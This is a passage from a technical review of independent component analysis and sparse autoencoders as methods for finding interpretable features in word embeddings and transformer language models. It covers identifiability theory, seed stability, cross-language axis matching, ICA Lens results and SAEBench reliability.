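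This would make "the features of this layer on this corpus" well defined. It would not determine the strength of each feature on a particular token, which requires further assumptions such as sparsity. It also would not provide an algorithm that works with a realistic number of tokens.

It also would not show that the network uses the features. The theorem depends only on the distribution of activations at one layer. Replacing all later layers with random weights would leave that distribution and its sources unchanged, even though the rest of the network would no longer use them.

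*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a real example, as Shi and colleagues recount it. A standard SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one direction of high variance, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's later activations and output assigned two. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Showing that a network uses a feature therefore requires an intervention, such as removing or changing the feature and measuring the effect.

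### Guarantees based on sparsity

Recent theory for SAEs replaces independence with assumptions about which features are active together. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same feature strengths, up to order and sign. They prove this under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low.
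- The data cover the activation space densely enough.
- The dictionary roughly preserves the length of any code whose active entries come from two observed activity patterns.
- The activity patterns are varied enough.

The third condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property because it applies only to combinations that occur in the data. The fourth allows features to be correlated, but requires that for each feature, two tokens can share that feature and no other. Strict hierarchies violate this requirement. For example, any two tokens with the "lion" feature also share the feature for the letter L. So although the fourth condition is weaker than independence, it still excludes strict hierarchies, one of the most common kinds of dependence in text.

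The definition compares training runs with one another, not with the features the network uses. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable strengths, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features.

Other results compare the dictionary with the true features in a model of the data. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that a variant of the SAE recovers the features under such a model. Also in 2025, Cui and colleagues found that the SAE optima they could calculate recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

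### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If training reliably found a unique set of directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same directions. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

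SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, with about 33,000 latents, but only 30 percent on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were still easy to interpret, so a clear description is not evidence that a direction is unique.

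A similarity of 0.7 is a generous threshold. It is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but it allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart, whereas the ICA theorem determines each column exactly. These percentages therefore overstate how closely the directions agree.

Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent agreement for GPT-2. One of them, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used a ReLU with an L1 penalty. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than those with the top-$k$ rule.

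A larger experiment suggests that part of the disagreement is about axes within a shared subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-$k$ SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

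The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The directions of individual unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but the subspace they spanned was similar.

This resembles the Gaussian block in ICA, where the data determine a subspace but not its axes. In a synthetic test with known features in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. The match in GPT-2 is less striking than it sounds because the unstable latents span about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size share at least a third of their dimensions.

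Disagreement between seeds does not show that the features are unidentifiable. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE's training loss, and a loss can have many local optima even when the distribution determines the columns. SAEs are also not trained to find independent sources, so their failures are not direct evidence about an ICA model. The failures do show that low reconstruction error and sparsity, as current SAEs achieve them, leave many directions undetermined.

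## What has ICA found in word embeddings?

In word embeddings, ICA finds axes that people can often name, such as food, first names or ships. It also finds many of the same axes in embeddings of different languages. But the axes remain dependent on one another, so they are not the independent sources of the ICA model.

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, whatever sentence the word appears in. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn the vectors from large bodies of text, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. For ICA, each word is one observation. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the word vectors, with the average vector subtracted, ICA looks for a square matrix $B$ that makes the columns of

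$$S = XB$$

as independent as possible. Each column of $S$ is a component, or axis, and contains one value for every word. Researchers interpret an axis by reading the words with the largest values on it.

In studies from 2003 and 2010, Timo Honkela and colleagues, including Aapo Hyvärinen, applied ICA to tables that count how often each word occurs in each context, a method they called WordICA. Klindt and colleagues list it among the earliest attempts to find hidden concepts in word representations, and report that its components were interpretable and agreed with the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. In 2005, Jaakko Väyrynen and Honkela compared ICA on such tables with singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind PCA, and concluded that ICA was closer to human intuition.

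### The word intruder test

A list of top words can look meaningful to someone who hopes it is. The word intruder test reduces this risk by adding a word that doesn't belong. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings, mostly on news text, and fitted 512 ICA components. For each end of each axis, they showed annotators the four most extreme words and one intruder, which ranked high on some other axis. If the four words belong together, the intruder should be easy to spot.

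With two ends per axis, there are 1,024 tests, and guessing would solve about 205 of them. Three people and GPT-3.5 took the test, as did, on a smaller scale, GPT-4 (in the version published in 2024).

| Annotator | Intruders found, word2vec axes | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317 | – | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | – | 524 |

The human scores understate the difference between ICA and word2vec because they include lucky guesses. If the annotators either recognised an intruder or guessed at random, they recognised about 276 for ICA and 141 for word2vec. They also agreed on the correct intruder in 190 cases for ICA and 90 for word2vec. The models' scores are not directly comparable with the human scores, because a model had to be right in at least three of five word orders. A model that guessed at random for each order would pass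 only about 6 percent of tests.

Most ICA axes have a meaning at only one end. Musil and Mareček assign each word to the axis on which it has its largest absolute value, and count an axis as one-sided if more than 70 percent of its words lie on the same side. They report about 361 one-sided axes and 161 others. These counts add up to slightly more than the 512 axes they fitted. They suspect that the axes that are not one-sided mostly contain noise. If every meaningful axis is one-sided, the 276 recognised intruders correspond to 54 percent of the axes.

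Multiplying two components finds words that have both properties. In an embedding trained on fiction, the top words for the product of a "sound" axis and an "animals" axis include *growl*, *barking* and *purr*. Other axes are much more specific. The news embedding has separate axes for years, basketball scores and percentages, and one for the surnames of famous people called David.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that the test is expensive to run with human annotators and gives only a yes-or-no result for each dimension. Sparse coding also does well on the test. Klindt and colleagues report that it raised annotators' accuracy from 57 to 71 percent in a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues, so a good score does not show that independence is what makes an axis interpretable.

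### The same axes in seven languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, asked whether different embeddings have the same axes. They took fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on its own corpus, and ran FastICA separately on 50,000 words per language.

ICA returns axes in an arbitrary order, so the axes had to be matched across languages. For English and Spanish, about 12,000 translation pairs were used to compute the correlation between each of the 300 English axes and each of the 300 Spanish ones. The two axes with the highest correlation were paired first, then the next two, and so on. Matched ICA axes were clearly correlated, while most unmatched ones were not. The best-matched axes across all seven languages concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names,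 plants, and meals. PCA axes matched the same way agreed much less well.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the agreement with a translation test. After matching the axes, they found the nearest foreign word to each English test word and counted how often it was a correct translation. They compared this with two methods that use the translation pairs to fit a map between the languages, least squares, which allows any linear map, and the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections. In a second version of the test, they first distorted each embedding with its own random linear map.

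| Method | Correct, original embeddings | Correct, after random distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA does far better than PCA, but Yamagiwa and colleagues overstate its performance when they call it comparable to the supervised baselines. It matches Procrustes, one of those baselines, only after the embeddings are distorted in a way that no rotation can undo. The distortion barely affects ICA because whitening reduces it to a rotation.

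ICA scored higher, at 43.3 percent, on a second collection of embeddings, which its makers had already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the improvement to the alignment. But the score was still 43.3 percent after the random distortion destroyed the alignment, so the cause must be something else, such as the text used to train the embeddings.

The same study also matched axes with contextual vectors from the language model BERT and with five image models. One axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer in the image models and for the words *beer*, *bottle* and *wine* in fastText. The evidence is how strongly the matched axes correlate, not how many there are, because the procedure always finds partners. Across all the image models, it matched more PCA axes (292) than ICA axes (276).

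### Comparing rotations

All whitened versions of an embedding differ only by a rotation, so they contain the same information. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared several rotations with an automated intruder test, which divides the distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (a rotation from factor analysis) 1.26, and PCA 1.13.

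Heavy tails in an axis raise this score, whatever the words mean. The top words on a heavy-tailed axis all have large values there and the intruder does not, which alone puts the intruder further from them. The tests with people and language models don't have this bias.

Varimax is also closer to ICA than the comparison suggests. It looks for a rotation that makes products of squared coordinates small, and for each word vector $y$

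$$\sum_{j\neq k}y_j^2y_k^2 = \lVert y\rVert^4 - \sum_jy_j^4.$$

Rotation does not change the length of $y$, so the left side is small when the fourth powers are large. On whitened data, varimax therefore maximises total kurtosis, as kurtosis-based ICA does. FastICA used the more robust $\log\cosh$ contrast here, which may explain its better score.

ICA also concentrates a word's meaning in fewer numbers. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only each word's ten largest values, ICA solved 37 percent of word analogies, varimax 18 percent and PCA 13 percent. With all 300 values, every rotation solved 54 percent.

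Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) later scaled each word's vector of ICA values to length one, in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. The cosine similarity of two words, a standard measure of how alike they are, can then be calculated by multiplying their values on each axis and adding the products. For *ultraviolet* and *light* the total is 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from a single axis for the spectrum. PCA gives the same total but spreads it over many axes. Scaling also improved the intruder scores for both methods.

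They propose a significance test for deciding which axes matter for a word. For *light*, it selects the axes for the spectrum, function words and boxing, presumably because boxing has weight classes such as light heavyweight. They also find more than 100 axes shared by GloVe and four language models. Scaling each vector separately makes the components easier to read, but they no longer fit the ICA model because the scaling is nonlinear and makes each word's squared values sum to one.

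### How dependent are the components?

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains between components after ICA. For each pair of components, scaled to variance one, they computed $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$. This equals 1 when the components are independent, and the excess over 1 is the cross-cumulant $\mathrm{cum}(S_i,S_i,S_j,S_j)$ from the earlier sections.

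| Top words of the two axes | $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ |
|---|---|
| *dna* and *acid* | 2.32 |
| *greek* and *goddess* | 2.00 |
| *dishes* and *beer* | 1.93 |
| *dishes* and *statesman* | 0.99 |

We can read these values as rates of co-occurrence. If two sources are rarely active and each has a constant strength when active, $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ is approximately the probability that both are active, divided by what it would be under independence. A value of 2 then means that they are active together twice as often as they would be if they were independent.

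A few unusual words do not explain the result. Of the embedding's 253,854 words, the six that contribute most to the value for *dna* and *acid*, including *ribose* and *deoxyribose*, account for only 0.07 of the 2.32.

Components that depend more strongly on each other tend to be closer in meaning. Oyama and colleagues took the 100 most skewed components and asked GPT-4o mini whether each one's top words were closer to those of its most dependent partner or to those of a weakly dependent component. It chose the dependent partner in 69 percent of comparisons and the other in 27 percent. With the fifth most dependent partner, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 percent. Not every component has a meaning to compare, though, since one of their 300 mainly reflects word frequency.

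These measurements contradict the square ICA model, but we can't determine from them whether the underlying properties are dependent, outnumber the dimensions, or both. The values also understate how dependent the properties of words are, because ICA fits its axes to reduce dependence. For example, the earlier features for the initial letter L and the word "lion" would have a value of about 100, but ICA would replace them with a nearly independent pair.

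Dependence between squares does not by itself make the axes ambiguous, because the theorems for mean-independent sources allow it. But those theorems probably do not apply here. The meaningful axes are one-sided, and words such as *ribose* have large values on both axes of a pair. A high value on one axis therefore tends to predict a higher average on the other, which violates mean independence.

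The dependence between components can still be useful for compressing an embedding. Oyama and colleagues reduced 300 dimensions to ten by averaging groups of dependent components, and obtained a correlation of 0.18 with human judgements of word similarity, compared with 0.12 for random groups. *SCDTour* (2025) also orders and merges ICA axes, but to detect words whose meaning has changed over time, and reports that merging preserved performance.

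### Identifiability or shared data?

Separately fitted axes can match across languages only if the embeddings have similar distributions, up to a linear map. Those distributions must also determine one set of axes clearly enough for FastICA to find it each time.

The similarity comes from the data and the training method. People write about food, plants and countries in every language, and the same program produced all seven embeddings. The Procrustes result shows the similarity without using ICA, since a single rotation translates 85 percent of the test words.

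Identifiability would predict this clear preference for one set of axes. Gaussian embeddings would give unrelated axes in each language, but the English axes have a median excess kurtosis of 30, and the Chinese axes, the least extreme of the seven languages, have a median of 12. Chance could not easily produce such values, because with 50,000 words in 300 dimensions, pointing a direction along a single word's vector adds only about 1.8 to its excess kurtosis (by the $d^2/n$ rule from the section on noise).

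So the agreement is evidence of both, but only of a weak form of identifiability. It suggests that the distribution largely determines what ICA returns, not that ICA returns the true sources. If two languages have the same dependent features, ICA could return the same wrong axes for both, as in the four-point example.

The agreement is also far from complete. If ICA found exactly the same 300 axes in two languages, matching them would give a full map between the embeddings, and translation should be nearly as accurate as with a fitted map. Instead, accuracy is 19.5 percent with matched axes and 85 percent with a fitted map. Whitening may cause part of the loss, because it enlarges directions with little variance. Fitting a Procrustes map between whitened embeddings would show how much, but the published comparison does not include this test.

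Comparing embeddings of a single language would separate the two explanations better. One could train one pair of embeddings on two halves of the same news archive and another pair on news and fiction. If the axes matched within the archive but not between news and fiction, the ICA solution would be reproducible but specific to the text. The axis for people called David suggests that some axes would disappear. The cross-language comparison is poorly suited to detecting such axes because it relies on about 5,000 English dictionary words.

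A recent result on multilingual models also limits how universal the axes can be. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies ICA to models that embed several languages in one space, and finds a component that appears to carry a language-specific signal. In a task with English and French sentences, the words with the most extreme values on this component were related to America and France. This explanation was less convincing on other datasets, where the words formed no clear group. The comparison of seven separate embeddings could not have found such an axis, because all the words in each embedding share one language. *ICA Lens* applies ICA to the embedding tables of language models, as well as to the activations of later layers.

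## What does ICA find inside transformer language models?

In small language models, ICA finds directions that people can usually describe. Some correspond to a single word, such as *after*, and others to something broader, such as the language of video games. On some benchmarks, these directions do about as well as the latents of sparse autoencoders. But ICA can find at most as many directions in a layer as the layer has dimensions, and there seems to be no published test of whether fitting it again would find the same ones.

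A transformer language model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and most ICA studies of language models take their activations from it.

### A baseline from 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAEs with individual dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA. Their main model was Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. To score a direction, they showed GPT-4 text on which the direction was highly active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other fragments of text. Half of these were fragments on which the direction was highly active, and half were random. A direction's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity, and they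 averaged the scores of 150 directions for each method.

SAEs scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had hardly any advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain why ICA was the best of the alternatives. They argue that interference from many other features is roughly Gaussian, so a direction that carries a feature should stand out by its heavy tails. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between kurtosis and the interpretability score is 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table.

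They tested whether the SAE led because its latents are sparser. An SAE latent is zero on most tokens, whereas an ICA component is non-zero on nearly every token, which may make it harder to predict. Keeping only the strongest ICA components active on each token closed only a small part of the gap. Overcompleteness probably doesn't explain the lead either, because SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

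The ICA fit itself may have been poor. FastICA converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues gave it only about 4 million residual-stream activations. One of the researchers put this at 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs received, in a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post that announced the paper. The researcher said that a better fit might beat the published baseline, but doubted that more data would add much, because ICA cannot learn an overcomplete basis and so cannot learn rare features. This reasoning is only partly right. ICA cannot return more than 512 directions, but it does favour rare features if their variance is large.

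In the residual stream, the main problem is more likely to have been the optimisation than a lack of data. By the $d^2/n$ rule from the section on noise, aligning a direction with a single activation adds only about 0.07 to the excess kurtosis in 512 dimensions with 4 million activations.

### Getting FastICA to converge

In *ICA Lens*, Sida Liu and Feijiang Han blame the software. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard version of FastICA, which Liu and Han found unreliable on language models. A few tokens have activations of enormous length, and a few components can keep changing long after the others have settled.

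Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They used a million residual-stream activations per layer, sampled from Pile-10k, a small extract of a public text collection. For comparison, each of the public Gemma Scope SAEs was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

They made three changes to the usual procedure:

- They divided every activation by its length before centring and whitening.
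- If some components had not settled, they accepted the fit as long as 95 percent of them had.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed each convergence rule before any halving.

| Activations per layer | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, relaxed rule | Normalised, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
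| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8. A more lenient definition of success, which allows up to 38 of GPT-2's 768 components to remain unsettled, raised it to 10. Liu and Han keep the unsettled components but mark them as unstable.

Convergence shows that the search has stopped moving, but the directions it found may still be products of chance. In the first row, with only a thousand activations, 9 layers passed the strict rule, more than with a million. A thousand points in 768 dimensions are too few to determine 768 directions, because a direction that follows a single point would gain about 590 in excess kurtosis.

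Normalisation also changes the statistical model. If $x = As$, the normalised activation is

$$\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} = A\,\frac{s}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Dividing each activation by its length leaves the mixing matrix unchanged but multiplies every source by the same random factor $1/\lVert x\rVert$, so independent sources generally become dependent. It also turns any constant offset in the activations into a varying term. The classical identifiability theorem therefore does not cover these fits, even if the original features are independent. The practical effect may be small if most activations have similar lengths.

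### What the components respond to

In all three models, the ICA directions had even higher kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs, while random directions were close to Gaussian. This shows that the algorithm worked, but it is weak evidence about features because ICA maximises non-Gaussianity.

The size of the kurtosis is more informative. Liu and Han list it for 50 randomly chosen GPT-2 components, and we calculate a median of about 24. Chance does not explain these values, because a direction that followed a single activation would gain only about 0.6. A feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens with constant strength has an excess kurtosis of 95, so it would have to supply about half of the variance along a direction to produce a value of 24, though a rarer feature could supply less. In the earlier example with 24,576 equally strong features, a single feature's direction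 had an excess kurtosis of only 0.098. ICA seems to be finding features, or groups of features, that are much stronger than the ones in that example.

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged components from each model, including components of the embedding tables. Annotators looked at the text where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested it with prompts that should or should not activate the component. For example, a component labelled "After" had a value of $-22.7$ in "The puppy ran after the ball" and $1.5$ when "through" replaced "after". The annotators labelled only one sign of each component, positive or negative, depending on which had the strongest example.

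| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

If the sample is representative, between 79 and 90 percent of converged components would get a high-confidence label from the same annotators. Of the 150 components, 54 respond to particular words, 33 to short phrases, and 11 to features of spelling, such as the letter Z. The others include components that respond to the Turkish language, to references to a spokesperson, and to references back to one of two alternatives the text has just introduced.

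Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs. They truncated the text before a token and looked for the shortest passage that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Components in early layers mostly needed only the token itself. Those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers. High-kurtosis components tended to need less context, with rank correlations between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$. This may explain why kurtosis correlates with interpretability, since a pattern visible in one or two words is easier to describe.

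The word *bank* shows how components combine. In a test paragraph, it refers twice to a financial institution and twice to the edge of a river. The embedding gives all four the same components, because it depends only on the token. Inside GPT-2, the *bank* in "sitting on the grassy bank" activates components for water, location and posture. The last *bank* also means a river bank, but it activates components for finance. The words that make its meaning clear, "of earth holding the river in place", come afterwards, and a component's value in GPT-2 depends only on the text up to and including the current token. An annotator who sees the whole sentence can easily forget this.

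### How much do the labels prove?

A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of prompts, and fully supported 121 labels, partly supported 6 and rejected none. This is good evidence that the labels predict something about the components. However, the check was not fully independent, because the expert saw each original label before writing the prompts and often revised it.

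The more serious gap is that Liu and Han do not report labels for random directions or SAE latents as controls under the same protocol, so we don't know whether 127 out of 150 is a high score. A patient annotator who can revise a label after each test might find a description for many kinds of direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. An automated test could still score descriptions of the latents highly, even though the latents did not recur across seeds. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

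An untrained transformer still gives each token its own embedding, so ICA might find components for individual words there too. Repeating the audit on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how many of the labels depend on what the model has learned. The 2023 comparison is somewhat reassuring because ICA directions scored higher than random directions in the same trained model, but it used a different scoring method and a smaller model.

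Reproducibility is also untested. Liu and Han do not compare components from different starting points, separate halves of the data or different corpora. They use their relaxed rule to check whether a component stops moving within one run, but under the ICA theorem, every sufficiently large sample should give the same component. Fitting ICA to two separate sets of documents would be an easy test. Liu and Han suggest that refitting ICA on different datasets could reveal directions specific to a task or a type of text. If so, some of the components describe the corpus as much as the model.

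They also do not report how dependent the components remain on one another. In word embeddings, Oyama and colleagues found that some pairs of ICA components were active together about twice as often as they would be if they were independent. Readable labels do not test the ICA model directly, but the same measurement on activations would.

### Can a few components replace many latents?

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs. They split each ICA component into a positive and a negative half so that the values would be non-negative, like those of an SAE latent.

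The first test, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can classify text. For each category, such as world news, SAEBench picks the $k$ features whose average activity best separates the category from the rest and trains a linear classifier on them. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and more accurate than both PCA and ITDA, another method that builds a dictionary with little training. In one layer of Gemma, ICA did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so its small basis alone does not explain the result.

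The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes features instead of reading them. It trains one classifier per category, sets the $N$ features most associated with a category to zero, and measures the damage to each classifier. The score is high if the edit harms that category's classifier much more than the others. ICA beat public SAEs in all three models when $N$ was small or medium, but SAEs matched or beat it at larger $N$.

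Removing the same number of features, $N$, can be a larger edit for ICA than for a dictionary with more latents. A full ICA basis for GPT-2 has 1,536 halves, so removing 500 features takes away about a third of the basis, but less than 2 percent of a dictionary with 30,000 latents. A single ICA component may also carry more of the activation than a single latent. Comparing edits that change the activation by the same amount would be fairer.

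The benchmark also has a problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the SAEBench scores on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations with known features. True quality in the table is the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the matching true directions. A good benchmark's scores should correlate with true quality when the task concerns features that the SAE could have learned, but the correlation should be near zero for rarer features that do not fit in its dictionary.

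| Test | Budget ($k$ or $N$) | Correlation with true quality, learnable features | Correlation, features outside the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

At $N = 10$, TPP is unrelated to how well an SAE has found the features it could learn. It is also noisy when $N$ is small. On one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the average score at $N = 50$ was 0.094, and two single-run scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With $N$ at 50 or more, the score fell during training for every SAE that Chanin tested, which would imply that training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

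ICA's clearest win over SAEs is therefore on TPP, a weak measure of feature quality, and at the budgets where TPP is least reliable. Liu and Han mention Chanin's warning and don't rely on TPP alone. They also average over layers and datasets, which reduces the noise but does not change what the score measures.

Sparse probing is more trustworthy, but it can make different methods look equal. At $k = 16$, almost every SAE in Chanin's experiment identified single learnable features with accuracy above 0.99, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and an SAE could therefore tie despite a difference of that size. Chanin found that a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the benchmarks, so repeating the ICA comparison with it would help. ICA's advantage over PCA is easier to interpret, because both methods use linear components of the same activations.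 This advantage suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

Only partly. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Among the 50 audited components of each model, the results were:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
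| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A similarity of 0.44 is well above chance, since the best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. But it still corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of 0.7 when they compared SAEs trained with different seeds, and by that standard none of the 50 Qwen components has a counterpart in the SAE.

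Liu and Han may be right that the two methods are complementary, but the mismatch also means that ICA and SAEs do not confirm each other's directions. If the network had one set of features and both methods recovered them accurately, every ICA component would have an almost exact match in the larger SAE dictionary. Differences in the data and in normalisation may account for some of the gap, as may superposition, since square ICA has too few components to separate every feature in an overcomplete mixture.

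In a GPT-2 sentence about a visit to the bank, ICA components for finance stayed active across *bank*, *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*, while most SAE latents peaked on a single word. We would expect broader components from ICA because it has only 768 directions available, but one sentence is not enough to establish a general difference.

Where the directions matched, Liu and Han used the ICA labels to question some public SAE labels. One Gemma latent was labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement", but its nearest ICA component responded to stories centred on women. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a cheerful sentence about a woman and 77.0 when a man replaced her. The drop suggests that the public label is incomplete, but the ICA label is incomplete too, because the latent still responds strongly to the sentence about a man.

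### A compact basis is not a complete list

Even if every component were a real feature, a full ICA basis for a GPT-2 layer would contain only about 3 percent of the 24,576 features in the earlier example. The high share of readable components tells us nothing about the other 97 percent, because the annotators sampled only components that ICA had found.

Reconstruction also cannot show whether the directions are features, because any 768 linearly independent directions reproduce every activation exactly. In layers that pass only after Liu and Han halve the number of components, reconstruction is no longer exact, because FastICA then keeps only the leading principal components.

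Other studies use ICA to find groups of neurons in transformers that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by treating the outputs of a model's MLP neurons like fMRI signals. *FNF* (2026) compares such groups between models to determine whether two models belong to the same family. *FNF* uses spatial ICA, which assumes that maps across neurons are independent, not that features are independent across tokens. Its results therefore do not test whether the residual stream is a mixture of independent features.

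*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that Cunningham and colleagues found no gain from ICA over SAEs and that Liu and Han reached comparable performance. No one seems to have independently replicated *ICA Lens* yet, although its code and fitted components are public. We also know of no overcomplete ICA fit to a language model's activations. Liu and Han name overcomplete ICA as a natural next step and cite OverICA, which we estimated earlier could process GPT-2 Small in about two days, though without a guarantee at that dictionary size. Memory is a problem for larger models even with square ICA. Liu and Han's online list of open work, *Future projects*, explains that their program loads all of a layer's activations into memory at once, which becomes a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.
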